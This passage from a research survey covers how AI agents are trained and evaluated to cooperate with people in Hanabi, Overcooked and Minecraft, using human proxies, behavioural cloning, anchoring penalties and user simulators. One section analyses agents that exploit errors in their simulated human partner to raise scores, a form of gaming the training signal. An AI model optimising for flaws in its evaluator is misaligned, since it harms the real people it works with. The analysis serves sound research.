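GPT-3.5 doesn't need to be able to play Hanabi either, because it only has to approve or reject each possible move. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. Turning these numbers into probabilities makes each approved move e (about 2.7) times as likely as a rejected one. With λ = 0.15, approval therefore gives a move an advantage of 0.15 · ln e = 0.15 points over a rejected one when the agent chooses. The researchers halved λ at regular intervals, so this advantage was less than 0.01 points by the end of training.

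Such a small bonus was enough partly because the agents began as level 1 Off-Belief Learning agents, which have no conventions of their own and use both colour and rank hints. The bonus led them to favour one kind of hint, and they continued to favour it as the bonus shrank because by then both players relied on it.

The method also tolerates mistakes in the anchor. With a simpler instruction, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer about 3% of the time, but the resulting agents were nearly identical to the originals. Randomly reversing 10% to 15% of the answers also barely changed cross-play scores. A language model can therefore be an adequate anchor without being a good player, at least when the instruction describes a simple rule.

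Adding the anchor to a finished agent without further training improved its cooperation with the instructed agents only slightly, by less than 0.2 points, and made it worse at playing with copies of itself. The agent needs training to learn how to play well under the new convention.

As described earlier, people scored far more with an instructed agent when they had seen its instruction. They rated the instruction's helpfulness at 6.2 out of 7. An instruction can replace human data in training, but the human partner then has to see it too. Recorded games show what people already do, so nobody has to explain the convention to the partner.

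### Data, conventions and partners

Selecting a convention can take much less data than learning to play like a person. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's language game, one message for each of the three landmarks is enough to identify the right code. In their traffic simulation, 20 recorded actions were enough. In a more realistic driving simulator, Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of human driving to help cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%.

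The 1,000 two-player Hanabi games contain about 65,000 moves, but they weren't enough to train a good anchor. A hint's meaning can depend on the whole state of the game, and a large network has to learn this from examples. Kantack needed only 376 recorded decisions because Cyclone's human model had 12 weights to fit, but such a simple model can represent only the habits its designer thought to include.

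The value of human data also depends on how arbitrary people's conventions are. Players on hanab.live use the written H-Group conventions. Under one of them, a hint that touches several new cards is about the player's oldest unhinted card if it touches that one, and otherwise about the newest card it touches. This convention would be hard to work out from the rules of Hanabi alone. But Off-Belief Learning still averaged 21.04 points with simulated players trained on games from the site, so much of what such players do must follow from sharing useful facts and acting sensibly on them. Human data adds the most where reasoning alone leaves several good options, as in the A/B game.

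The best approach also depends on who the partners are. Beginners may not follow any convention, so taking their hints literally is fairly safe. Experts who share a set of conventions expect a partner to know them, and records of the experts' own games are probably the most direct way to learn them. An agent that will play with both groups needs some way to tell them apart.

Researchers can combine the two approaches. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* trains a model of possible partners on simulated agents, which provide variety, and then uses a limited amount of human data to shift the model towards what people do. In the ten-round A/B game, the best agent used both kinds of knowledge by starting with the choice most people make and switching if its partner turned out to be an exception.

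## Simulated partners and real people

The most direct way to test an agent designed to work with people is to have people play with it, but measuring its performance precisely takes many games. When 56 people played Hanabi with BR-BC in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the standard error of the average score was 1.27 points, too large to detect a difference of a point or two between agents. If scores varied equally over 1,000 games, the standard error would fall to 0.3. Recruiting people for that many games is expensive, and a laboratory repeating the test would have to find different people.

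Researchers often test agents with a human proxy, a simulated person that the agents did not train with. The proxy can play as many games as the researchers need, and it follows the same policy with every agent.

A proxy can be the same kind of policy as the human model that the agent trains with, but it must be a separate policy. If the agent trained with the proxy, it would learn the proxy's quirks, and its test score would be a poor measure of how well it plays with other partners. Researchers usually avoid this by splitting the human recordings between the two models, as Carroll and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues trained one BC policy on 70% of the same Overcooked games and a proxy on the other 30%, which was only three to five games per layout. In the Forced Coordination layout, the proxy learned to imitate people from about 7,200 recorded decisions.

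*Optimal Behavior Prior* uses a different kind of proxy, a hand-written simulated person with some parameters fitted to human data. This simulated person generated the games for both training and testing, which made it possible to check how closely a learned human model matched it. The results depend on whether the simulated person is realistic.

### What a proxy has to get right

Suppose researchers use a proxy, P, to find out which of two agents, π₁ and π₂, works better with people, H. The agents must rank in the same order with the proxy as with people, even if their scores differ. If J is the score a pair earns, J(π₁, P) must be greater than J(π₂, P) whenever J(π₁, H) is greater than J(π₂, H). A clumsy proxy that lowers every agent's score by 20 points preserves this order, but the order can reverse if the proxy's errors hurt some agents more than others.

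This can happen even if the proxy predicts recorded moves perfectly. In a hypothetical ten-round A/B game, each match is worth 10 points, and people start with A and then copy their partner's previous move. When two such people play together, both choose A every time, so a BC proxy trained on their games learns always to choose A.

Now test two agents that both happen to start with B.

| Agent | Score with the proxy | Score with people |
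|---|---|---|
| Always chooses B | 0 | 90 |
| Starts with B, then copies its partner's last choice | 90 | 0 |

People quickly switch to B for the stubborn agent. With the agent that copies, they swap choices every round and never match. The proxy gets the order backwards because nobody in the recordings ever chose B, so the recordings couldn't show how people respond to it. (Real people would probably notice the swapping and stop, but the recordings wouldn't show that either.)

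Agents trained without human data often make moves that people don't. A test with such an agent therefore depends heavily on how the proxy behaves in situations for which it has little or no data.

### Four proxies for Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to build and check proxies for human Hanabi players. They trained BC policies with many different settings on 147,621 games from hanab.live, and kept the best two for two-player games and the best two for three-player games. They then improved each policy with HDR-IPPO, their method of self-play with a KL penalty, using penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.3.

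The self-play stage almost eliminated games in which the team lost all its lives.

| | Two-player proxies | Three-player proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-score games before self-play | 11.4% and 17.7% | 75.8% and 66.0% |
| Zero-score games after self-play | 0.10% and 0.04% | 0.34% and 0.20% |
| Average score with copies, after self-play | 22.55 and 22.97 | 20.88 and 21.21 |
| Average score in the human games | 23.09 | 22.94 |
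| Human moves predicted, after self-play | 63% and 63% | 43% and 44% |

The proxies became slightly worse at predicting human moves. Dizdarević and colleagues report that the two-player proxies were 3 and 8 percentage points less accurate than the BC policies, but the averages they give elsewhere, 67% for the BC policies and 63% for the proxies, imply a loss of about 4 points. An accuracy of 63% is better than it sounds because a Hanabi position often has several sensible moves. The person's move was among the proxy's two most likely moves 82% of the time and its four most likely 95% of the time.

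The researchers also compared the proxies with people on two measures. The first is how much players know about the cards they play, where 0 means nothing, 0.5 means colour or rank, and 1 means both. It averaged 0.44 in the two-player human games and 0.43 to 0.44 for the proxies. The second is how often players give a hint when they have a token. People did so 47% of the time and the proxies 45% to 48%.

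These averages show that the proxies hint about as much as people do, but not that their hints mean the same things. Two players with opposite conventions could both match the human averages and still misunderstand each other. The move predictions and the proxies' success in cooperating with the BC policies are better evidence about conventions.

These checks all use games between people or between simulated players, so none tests how the proxies respond to a partner that plays strangely. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the proxies can cope because they remember the whole game and can take account of a partner who is using a different convention. But the proxies learned only from hanab.live games and from playing with copies of themselves, and neither source shows what a person does when a partner's hints stop making sense.

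The proxies also represent a particular group of people. Players on hanab.live generally follow the H-Group conventions and score highly. A beginner who doesn't know these conventions would be a very different partner. The lowest score among the 101,096 two-player games is 1, so the collection probably leaves out games in which the pair lost all three lives, which score 0.

Dizdarević and colleagues describe games with real people as the ultimate validation of their proxies, and leave them to future work.

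### Test partners that resemble training partners

Testing with proxies can also favour agents trained in a similar way. In Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge, one contestant was an HDR-IPPO agent, like the proxies, though it learned from far fewer games. Another, BR-BC, trained with a behavioural cloning (BC) policy, and each proxy had also been a BC policy before self-play. If BC tends to produce certain errors, these contestants may have had an advantage in dealing with them.

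The advantage of training with partners similar to the proxies can't have been decisive, since Off-Belief Learning used no human data and led the two-player contest among agents within the data limit. But the advantage could change the order of agents with similar scores. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server and allow each registered entrant 1,000 games. This prevents entrants from tuning their agents to the proxies, but it doesn't reduce the similarity between the proxies and a contestant's training partners.

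Knott and colleagues found a likely case of this problem in Overcooked. They measured average reward with 20 simulated people, ten of them BC policies and ten hand-built models. Agents trained with a mixture of both kinds earned significantly more than agents trained only with BC policies, but the two groups of agents did about equally well on a separate set of robustness tests. The researchers attributed the higher reward to the similarity between the mixed training group and the mixed test group.

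### Do proxies rank agents as people do?

To answer this question, researchers have to test the same agents with both proxies and people, but many studies use only one. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with AI teammates, while Dizdarević and colleagues tested agents only with simulated players.

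Some evidence supports the use of proxies. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) justifies its use of a BC proxy in Overcooked by noting that, in earlier research, scores with such a proxy correlated well with scores with people. In Carroll and colleagues' study, BR-BC performed best with both the proxy and people, but its lead was smaller with people.

*ZSC-Eval* (2023) ranks five training methods in Overcooked by their scores with people, with a human proxy, and with a set of AI partners generated to behave in varied ways. In one layout, the proxy ranking differed from the human ranking only in the order of second and third place, which gives a rank correlation of 0.90. A random ranking would reach a correlation at least this high only about 4% of the time. The ranking from the generated partners was equally close to the human ranking in that layout and matched it exactly in another.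 Rankings don't show how far apart the methods were, though, so a proxy could produce the right order and still greatly exaggerate the differences.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* makes a larger comparison, of seven methods in all five original Overcooked layouts. Its own method trains an agent partly with copies of itself and partly with partners that lose points for coming close to certain game states. For instance, a partner that avoids one corner of the kitchen might carry its onions round the other way. The agent therefore learns to work with partners that do the same job in several ways.

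The researchers tested all seven methods with a BC proxy and with 40 people. Each person played a one-minute game for every combination of method and layout, 35 in all, without knowing which method they were playing with. The new method scored highest in all five layouts, both with the proxy and with people. The two tests therefore agreed on the best method, but such agreement is easiest when one method is well ahead, and it doesn't show whether the other six methods ranked in the same order in both tests.

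The same study suggests that cross-play between AI agents is a worse guide. The table below compares six of the methods by their average cross-play score over the five layouts and their deliveries per game with people. In MEP, the agent trains with a population that earns a bonus for varied behaviour. In E3T, it trains with a copy of itself that makes random moves 30% of the time. GAMMA is the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*.

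| Method | Average cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

State blocking is first in both columns, but the rankings below it have little in common. Fictitious co-play was second in cross-play but had only about half as many deliveries as E3T in games with people. Scores in Asymmetric Advantages are much higher than in the other layouts and distort the cross-play averages. Without that layout, self-play falls to last place, which agrees with the human games, but E3T is still second from last. The delivery counts are also an imperfect measure, since they may leave out the person's deliveries.

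| Study | Game | Human proxies | People | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | 60 | BR-BC led with both, but by less with people |
| Strouse and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | 114 | Fictitious co-play beat BR-BC with both |
| Knott and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | Preliminary trials only | None |
| *ZSC-Eval* | Overcooked | Yes | Yes | Nearly the same ranking in one layout |
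| Siu and colleagues | Hanabi | No | 241 | None |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | Hanabi | Yes | None | None |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | Overcooked | Yes | 40 | The same method led with both |

The studies that used both simulated partners and real people were all in Overcooked. Hanabi depends much more on conventions, so success in Overcooked is weak evidence that the Hanabi proxies rank agents correctly.

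Developers of AI assistants have a similar problem, because they often test an assistant with a language model playing the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in four countries. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, according to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). The simulated customers made assistants look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

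*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports better results for maths tutoring and document writing. When the simulated users had profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. But simulated users can be too easy to please. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a user asks for a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. The simulated user was about equally positive whether the assistant delivered image files or only prompts for making them.

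### Why people differ from their proxies

People adapt to an agent, as Carroll and colleagues saw in Overcooked. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study in which people who played with an AI agent tended to deliver dishes and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible effect on the team's score. A behavior-cloning (BC) proxy would keep dividing the work as people do with one another.

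People also learn. In the same research, pairs of human players improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. A proxy with a fixed policy doesn't get better with practice, so it can't show whether an agent is easy to get used to.

People also differ from one another, and a single BC policy can average away those differences. Suppose half of all people always choose A in the A/B game and the other half always choose B. A BC policy without memory, trained on all their games, picks at random in every round, which none of these people do. Over ten rounds with these people, an agent that picks at random in the first round and then copies its partner's last choice averages 95 points, while an agent that always chooses A averages 50. With the BC policy as a proxy for these people, both agents average 50, so testing with the proxy would reveal no benefit from adapting. A proxy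 with memory of its own earlier choices, like that of Dizdarević and colleagues, could avoid this error.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares the paths of BC policies with those of the people they learned from in three Overcooked layouts, and confirms that the policies miss some of the variety in human play. It concludes that tests with these policies can't fully compare methods.

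The way researchers record games can also distort a proxy. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that BC policies trained on human Overcooked games spend most of their time standing still. It suggests that the games ran too fast for people to react at every step, so the data contain many steps in which the person did nothing. An agent that did well with such a proxy might mainly be good at completing the task alone.

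Finally, people get tired, bored or annoyed, unlike a proxy. Someone who plays 35 games in a row may not try as hard in the last as in the first. The state-blocking study varied the order of the methods between participants so that fatigue and practice would affect all the methods about equally. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores are still averages over fresh and tired players.

### Scores and preferences

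People may dislike an agent even when they score well with it. Some members of Siu's team found this in an earlier Hanabi experiment in 2021, in which 29 people each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The researchers expected the Other-Play agent to do better and be better liked, since its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

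Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = .71). But when people compared the two directly, they strongly favoured SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three people who had each scored 24 in a game with the Other-Play agent totalled 57, 68 and 70 over three games with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

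Experienced players were especially critical of the Other-Play agent, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Experienced players expect a partner to act on their hints, and some were frustrated when the agent discarded cards they had just told it about. A few gave up trying to work with it, which made the games less mentally demanding, so a low workload rating didn't necessarily mean the agent was a good partner.

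Participants in the 2025 study with 241 people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally, and Off-Belief Learning agents were among the highest rated. The strong preference for SmartBot in the first experiment may therefore have depended on who took part, since many were experienced players.

The weak connection between scores and opinions held up better. Team scores correlated only 0.35 with people's ratings of teamwork, and only 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded. Scores therefore account for about 12% and 4% of the variation in ratings, respectively. Almost anyone can tell that a random player is a bad partner, but among competent agents the score is a poor predictor of which ones people like.

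In Overcooked, scores and ratings have tended to agree.

- In the state-blocking study, the highest-scoring method also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for coordination.
- *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that its agent came first in both scores and preferences, in kitchens where each chef has a limited view.
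- *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested three agents with 119 people. The agent with the highest team score also received higher ratings for trust and fluency than one of its two rivals. Its lead in ratings over the other rival, GAMMA, was not reported as significant.

People's ratings can capture differences between agents that scores miss. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* reports that adding its method to a BR-BC agent didn't raise scores in one layout, but people rated the agent more highly. The paper notes that people can make up for an agent's failings by doing the work themselves, so the score can't show how frustrating the agent was.

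Ratings also have problems, because people judge an agent after a few minutes of play and different studies ask different questions. To make results easier to compare, Attig and colleagues developed standard questionnaires using data from 409 people in three studies of work with AI and automated systems.

### Testing chosen situations

Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by having people play Overcooked with their agents, but people's behavior varied so much that this would have required huge samples. Average scores are also a poor way to detect rare failures. If an agent gets stuck in a situation that comes up in one game in 500, a study of 100 games has only an 18% chance of including it. But if 10,000 people each play one game, about 20 of them will run into it.

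The researchers therefore wrote the robustness tests described earlier, borrowing the idea from software engineering. They listed unusual situations, turned each into starting positions, and decided what the agent should do within a time limit. They also watched and played with trained agents to find more weaknesses. Each test has several variations, because moving one object on a counter can change what a trained agent does. The researchers ran each test 50 times and recorded how often the agent succeeded.

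| Type of test | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual kitchen | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Unusual partner | The partner is blocking the dispenser the agent needs | Take the item from a counter instead |
| Partner whose behaviour becomes clear only over time | The partner is moving at random | Take over the partner's work |

The tests and the average reward with simulated people often led to different conclusions. Agents trained with a single hand-built partner earned almost the same reward as those trained with a single BC partner, but handled unusual kitchens better. A researcher who looked only at the reward would have missed this improvement and might also have rejected the varied starting situations described earlier, which improved the test results but not the reward.

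The tests meant to require memory often don't, since a hand-built planner with almost no memory passed 75% of them. The test suite also covers only situations in which the right action is obvious. If the partner is empty-handed and the team needs both an onion and a dish, the agent could sensibly fetch either, and the better choice depends on what the partner prefers. Knott and colleagues left such cases out, so an agent could pass every test and still not know people's conventions.

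## When the model of the human is wrong

A human model is misspecified when it differs from the people the agent will meet in ways that affect the result. Using such a model as a simulated partner can mislead a test, but it does more harm in training, where the agent learns to rely on the model's flaws. Whether more recordings of human behavior will correct the model depends on where the error comes from.

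### Sources of error

The simplest problem is too little data. *Optimal Behavior Prior* describes a BC policy that learned from 20 games of Overcooked, each in a different kitchen. When paired with a copy of itself in five new kitchens, it never delivered a soup.

A BC policy trained on plenty of data can still fail in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a Hanabi agent starts hinting at cards the team no longer needs. If nobody in the recordings did this, the BC policy's reply depends on how its network happens to generalize, and a person might reply quite differently.

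A single policy can also average over people with different habits, as in the earlier A/B example, where each person always chooses one letter. In Coordination Ring, a BC policy that averages over clockwise and counterclockwise walkers might keep reversing direction.

The simulated person may have the wrong level of skill, and BC policies are often weaker than the people they imitate. An agent trained with a simulated partner that misses obvious plays may waste a second hint on a card that a real player would have played after the first.

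A human model can be accurate for one community of players and still be wrong for partners from another. More games from BoardGameArena, for example, would not have taught Hu and colleagues' agents the conventions of experts who play elsewhere.

Finally, most human models are fixed, but people learn. Carroll and colleagues' BR-BC agent could not learn during training that people would get used to its habits, because its training partner never did.

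### How training exploits errors

Let H be the real person's policy and M the model of it. An agent's score with the model is

J(π, M) = J(π, H) + [J(π, M) − J(π, H)]

where the term in brackets is the error in the score. Training maximizes the left side, so it favours policies that do well with people and also policies for which the error is large and positive. The algorithm has no way to tell the two apart.

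Suppose an agent is choosing among ten hints. People often give five of them, and the model's estimate of each one's value has a standard error of 0.2 points. People almost never give the other five, so the standard error for those is 2 points. With real people, each rare hint is worth one point less than each common one.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking common hint will seem about 0.2 points better than it is, on average, and the best-looking odd hint about 2.3 points better. Every odd hint is actually a point worse than a common one, but the best-looking odd hint will still seem better by 1.1 points on average, so the agent will pick an odd hint about four times in five. Longer training with the same model won't help, because the agent is already choosing the hint with the highest score under that model.

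Hu and colleagues suspect that something like this happened to their BR-BC agent in Hanabi. The BC policy averages 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself and 23.19 when paired with the agent. They consider 23.19 high for such a weak partner, and a sign that the agent may have overfitted to the model's imperfections. piKL3's best response reaches only 22.99 with the weakest level of piKL-IL, even though that level is a stronger player than the BC policy.

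The comparison is suggestive, but a best response should outscore an imitation even if it exploits nothing. BR-BC also had an easier task, with only one partner to adapt to and no penalty. A cleaner test would pair BR-BC with a second BC policy trained on different games by the same population. If the score fell well below 23.19, the agent must have learned something specific to its training partner.

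Exploitation can also affect how people behave. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent's strange moves may confuse people, who then abandon their usual habits or even quit. The model's predictions are then wrong for the rest of the game, even in situations where they would otherwise have been accurate.

### How much a small error can cost

Total variation distance is one way to express how accurate a human model needs to be. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each action. If a person hints 90% of the time and discards 10%, and the model predicts 89% and 11%, the distance is 0.01.

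Let ε be the largest such distance between the person and the model at any of the partner's moves, and let T be the number of moves the partner makes. We can derive the possible effect on the average Hanabi score in four steps.

1. Imagine two games running side by side with the same shuffled deck and the same agent. The person is the partner in one, and the model is the partner in the other.
2. As long as the two games have been identical, it is possible to match up the partners' random choices so that their next moves differ with probability at most ε.
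3. Over T moves, the probability that the partners ever differ is therefore at most Tε. It also can't exceed 1.
4. If they never differ, the two games end with the same score. If they do differ, the scores can be at most 25 points apart, because every score lies between 0 and 25.

Putting these together,

|J(π, H) − J(π, M)| ≤ 25 · min(1, Tε)

The hanab.live games mentioned earlier average about 65 moves, or roughly 33 for each player. With T = 33 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 8.25 points, so an error of one percentage point per move could in principle lower the score by a third of the maximum. Once ε exceeds about 3%, the bound reaches the maximum score of 25 and is no longer informative.

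The possible loss from training with the model is twice as large. Let π_M be the best response to the model and π_H the best response to the person. Then

J(π_M, H) ≥ J(π_M, M) − 8.25 ≥ J(π_H, M) − 8.25 ≥ J(π_H, H) − 16.5

The middle step holds because no policy does better with the model than π_M. The other two steps apply the bound, once to each agent.

This is a worst case that assumes one unexpected move can lose all 25 points. Losing a third life in Hanabi can come close to that, but most unexpected moves lose far fewer. In Overcooked, a chef can usually recover from one wrong prediction, although Carroll and colleagues' planner sometimes got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

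A more serious limitation is that ε has to hold in the situations the agent creates. Both imaginary games include the agent, so the model must accurately predict how people respond to the agent's moves. Recordings of people playing with one another may not include those situations. A model could be within 1% of human behaviour throughout the recordings but off by 50% after one of the agent's odd hints. Training makes this worse because it changes which situations come up and favours those where the model's errors raise the score.

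Ordinary measures of accuracy can't show that ε is small, even for the recorded games. Hu and colleagues' BC policy predicted 63.6% of human moves in games held out of training. That figure doesn't separate misses caused by errors in the model from those caused by people's unpredictability. It is also an average, so it can hide large errors in rare situations.

### What the penalty can and cannot repair

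A penalty for departing from human play limits exploitation by keeping the agent near situations the recordings cover. In the example with ten hints, suppose people give each common hint 100 times as often as each odd one, and the agent chooses the hint with the highest value of Q + λ · ln τ. With λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers an odd hint's score by 0.46 points relative to a common one, which usually isn't enough to cancel the odd hint's apparent lead of 1.1. With λ = 0.5, the difference is 2.3 points, and the agent will usually choose a common hint.

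The stronger penalty also blocks a rare hint that really is up to 2.3 points better, and the agent can't distinguish a good discovery from an error in the model. Hu and colleagues used the weaker setting in training and relied on search during the game to catch the worst mistakes.

The penalty constrains only the agent, so a human partner can still bring about situations that the recordings don't cover, however human-like the agent's play has been. A beginner, for example, may make a move that nobody in the recordings made. The anchor is a poor guide in these situations because it learned from the same recordings as the human model.

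An agent also inherits the faults of the policy it is anchored to. On the Hanabi leaderboard, a two-player agent penalized for deviating from a BC policy trained on 1,000 games was much weaker than one that treated an equally limited BC policy as its partner. Search can correct some weak play, which is how piKL3 produced simulated partners at several skill levels, but a missing convention is harder to fix.

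Suppose experts use a certain hint to mean "play your newest card", but the recordings come from people who don't. The anchor gives the hint a low probability in that situation, so the penalty discourages the agent from giving it. The simulated partner also wouldn't respond by playing its newest card, so the agent gains nothing from the hint. Reducing λ weakens the penalty but doesn't change how the partner responds. To learn the convention, the agent needs games from people who use it, or a description of it.

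### Starting from a competent player

A BC network normally begins with random weights, so it has to learn from human recordings both how to play and how people play. In 2022, *Optimal Behavior Prior* proposed separating these tasks. An agent first learns Overcooked through self-play in a wide range of kitchens. A copy of its network then learns to imitate people. The method relies on human play being closer to optimal than to random, so that a small amount of human data can correct the difference.

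The hand-written simulated person in these experiments played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and the BC policies trained on half of these games. The networks received the complete state of the kitchen instead of hand-chosen features, because designing features that suited every kitchen would have been hard.

A policy can have a low prediction error and still be unable to play the game. In the five test kitchens, the policy that started from random weights delivered nothing, while those that started from the self-play agent came much closer to the simulated person's score. All of them had almost the same cross-entropy loss. The simulated person waited on about 55% of timesteps, and the random-start policy kept its loss low mainly by giving too much probability to waiting.

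Better human models also led to better agents. In tests with a simulated person rather than real participants, agents trained as best responses to the models that started from self-play scored highest in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. These agents tended to stay out of the person's way, whereas self-play agents often forced the person to change course.

The method may suit Overcooked particularly well. In these kitchens, real people and self-play agents seemed to differ more in speed than in strategy, so most of what the network learned from self-play was also true of people. In Hanabi, a self-play agent would learn arbitrary conventions that the human data would have to overwrite.

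Later work combined imitation with planning instead. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained assistants to help people build houses in a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*. The person sees a blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant has to infer the plan from the person's actions. The researchers needed a simulated builder to train the assistant, and they compared eight candidates.

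Two of these learned to build through reinforcement learning without human data, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero, which combines learning with tree search. Three were BC policies trained on recordings of five people. The remaining three used piKL, with tree search guided by one of the BC policies. The table shows both reinforcement learning models and the BC and piKL versions that used all 18 recorded sessions. The loss measures how well each model predicted people building alone.

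| Simulated builder | Cross-entropy loss | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| BC | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The PPO builder worked much too fast and predicted people's actions very poorly. Its loss of 12.23 means it typically assigned a probability of about one in 200,000 to the action a person took. The BC builder predicted people best but worked too slowly, apparently because small mistakes led it into situations where it made more mistakes. The piKL builder predicted people almost as well and worked at nearly a human pace.

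Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each simulated builder and tested it with all the others. Overall, the piKL builders seemed to produce the best assistants. Testing with other builders is a useful check for exploitation, since a trick that works with only one builder should fail with the rest. But the builders may share errors, particularly those that learned from the same few recordings.

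Participants in a human study rated an assistant trained with the piKL builder 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that helper. With the piKL-trained assistant, they also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. The study didn't include assistants trained with the other simulated builders, so the evidence that piKL is the best choice comes only from simulation.

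Search may have worked well here because the BC builder's main fault was a lack of skill. A planner that knows what the finished house looks like can work out which block to place next, but it couldn't work out the meaning of an expert's hint in Hanabi in the same way.

### People with consistent habits

Laidlaw and Dragan had earlier proposed a human model that needs no recordings of the task, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022). They started from a common model called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually choose good actions but sometimes make random mistakes, and making a mistake once doesn't make the same mistake more likely later. Real people are more consistent. For example, someone who takes the longer route to work on Monday will probably take it again on Tuesday.

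The alternative is to assume that each person has a policy and keeps to it. The probability of a policy is

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the average return it earns and β sets how strongly the model favours good policies. Watching a person then reveals which policy they are likely to have.

Suppose 80% of people usually take the short route and 20% usually take the long one, and everyone takes their usual route nine days in ten. With no data on a particular person, the model gives the long route a probability of 26%. If that person then takes the long route four days in a row, the odds that it is their usual route rise to about 1,640 to 1, and the probability that they take it on the fifth day rises to about 90%. A model that treats each day separately would still predict 26%.

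A game like Overcooked has far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a network that takes the state of the kitchen and a set of random numbers, where each set produces a different policy. Training rewarded the policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. The researchers then trained a second network on thousands of games played by these simulated people to predict the next move from the game so far.

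The researchers tested the predictions on recordings of real people in three of the original layouts. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play policy did no better than random guessing. The new model predicted people nearly as well as a BC policy did, although it learned about each person only during a single game of less than three minutes.

As training partners, these simulated people produced better agents than Boltzmann rationality did, and the agents performed nearly as well as BR-BC. But the test partner was a BC proxy rather than a person. Agents with memory did about as well as agents without it, even though an agent needs memory to learn a partner's habits. The paper suggests that agents with memory may be harder to train. The test partner could also be part of the reason, since a BC policy tends to blend many people's habits, leaving less for an agent with memory to learn.

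The model still assumes that people are fairly good at the task and that the researchers know what those people are trying to achieve. It can represent someone who always takes the long way round the kitchen, but it would assign very little probability to someone refusing to cook with onions.

### Partners with hidden preferences

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) deals with people who want something other than the highest score. Its method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each simulated partner a private reward that puts randomly chosen weights on events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The partner learns to maximize this reward while a second player maximizes the ordinary score.

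Many of the resulting partners behave alike, so the method keeps a set whose members differ as much as possible in how often each event occurs. These partners make up half of a pool of 36. The other half learned from the ordinary reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The final agent trains with the whole pool.

The paper proves that for any fixed human policy, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weak because a private reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good for the partner, so the condition holds trivially. The theorem doesn't show that a random search over a few kinds of event will find the habits people really have.

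One experiment used Distant Tomato, the kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. The HSP agent averaged 277.9 points with this partner, while agents from three other methods averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. The difference was much smaller with most of the other scripted partners. With learned models of human players, HSP did about as well as the best alternative or only slightly better.

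The study also included 60 volunteers, divided among five layouts. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as many points as possible. They clearly preferred the HSP agent. When playing for points, they did about equally well with all the agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but better with HSP in Counter Circuit. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, teams with the HSP agent averaged 383 points, while teams with the other agents averaged 317 to 324.

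In Distant Tomato, HSP was the only agent that ever added tomatoes correctly to a pot that already held some. When people chose onions instead, it scored about as well as the other agents, so preparing for unusual preferences did little to lower its score. But with about 12 people per layout, the study could easily have missed small differences.

The method can only represent habits that show up in the chosen events. It represents a dislike of onions well, but might not capture a habit of hesitating whenever the agent comes near. The state-blocking method of 2026 uses a related idea, but with game states instead of events.

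### Generating new partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that uses recorded games to learn how players differ. An encoder network compresses a whole game into a short list of numbers, z, that summarizes how the player behaved. A decoder network then predicts the player's next move from z and the game so far.

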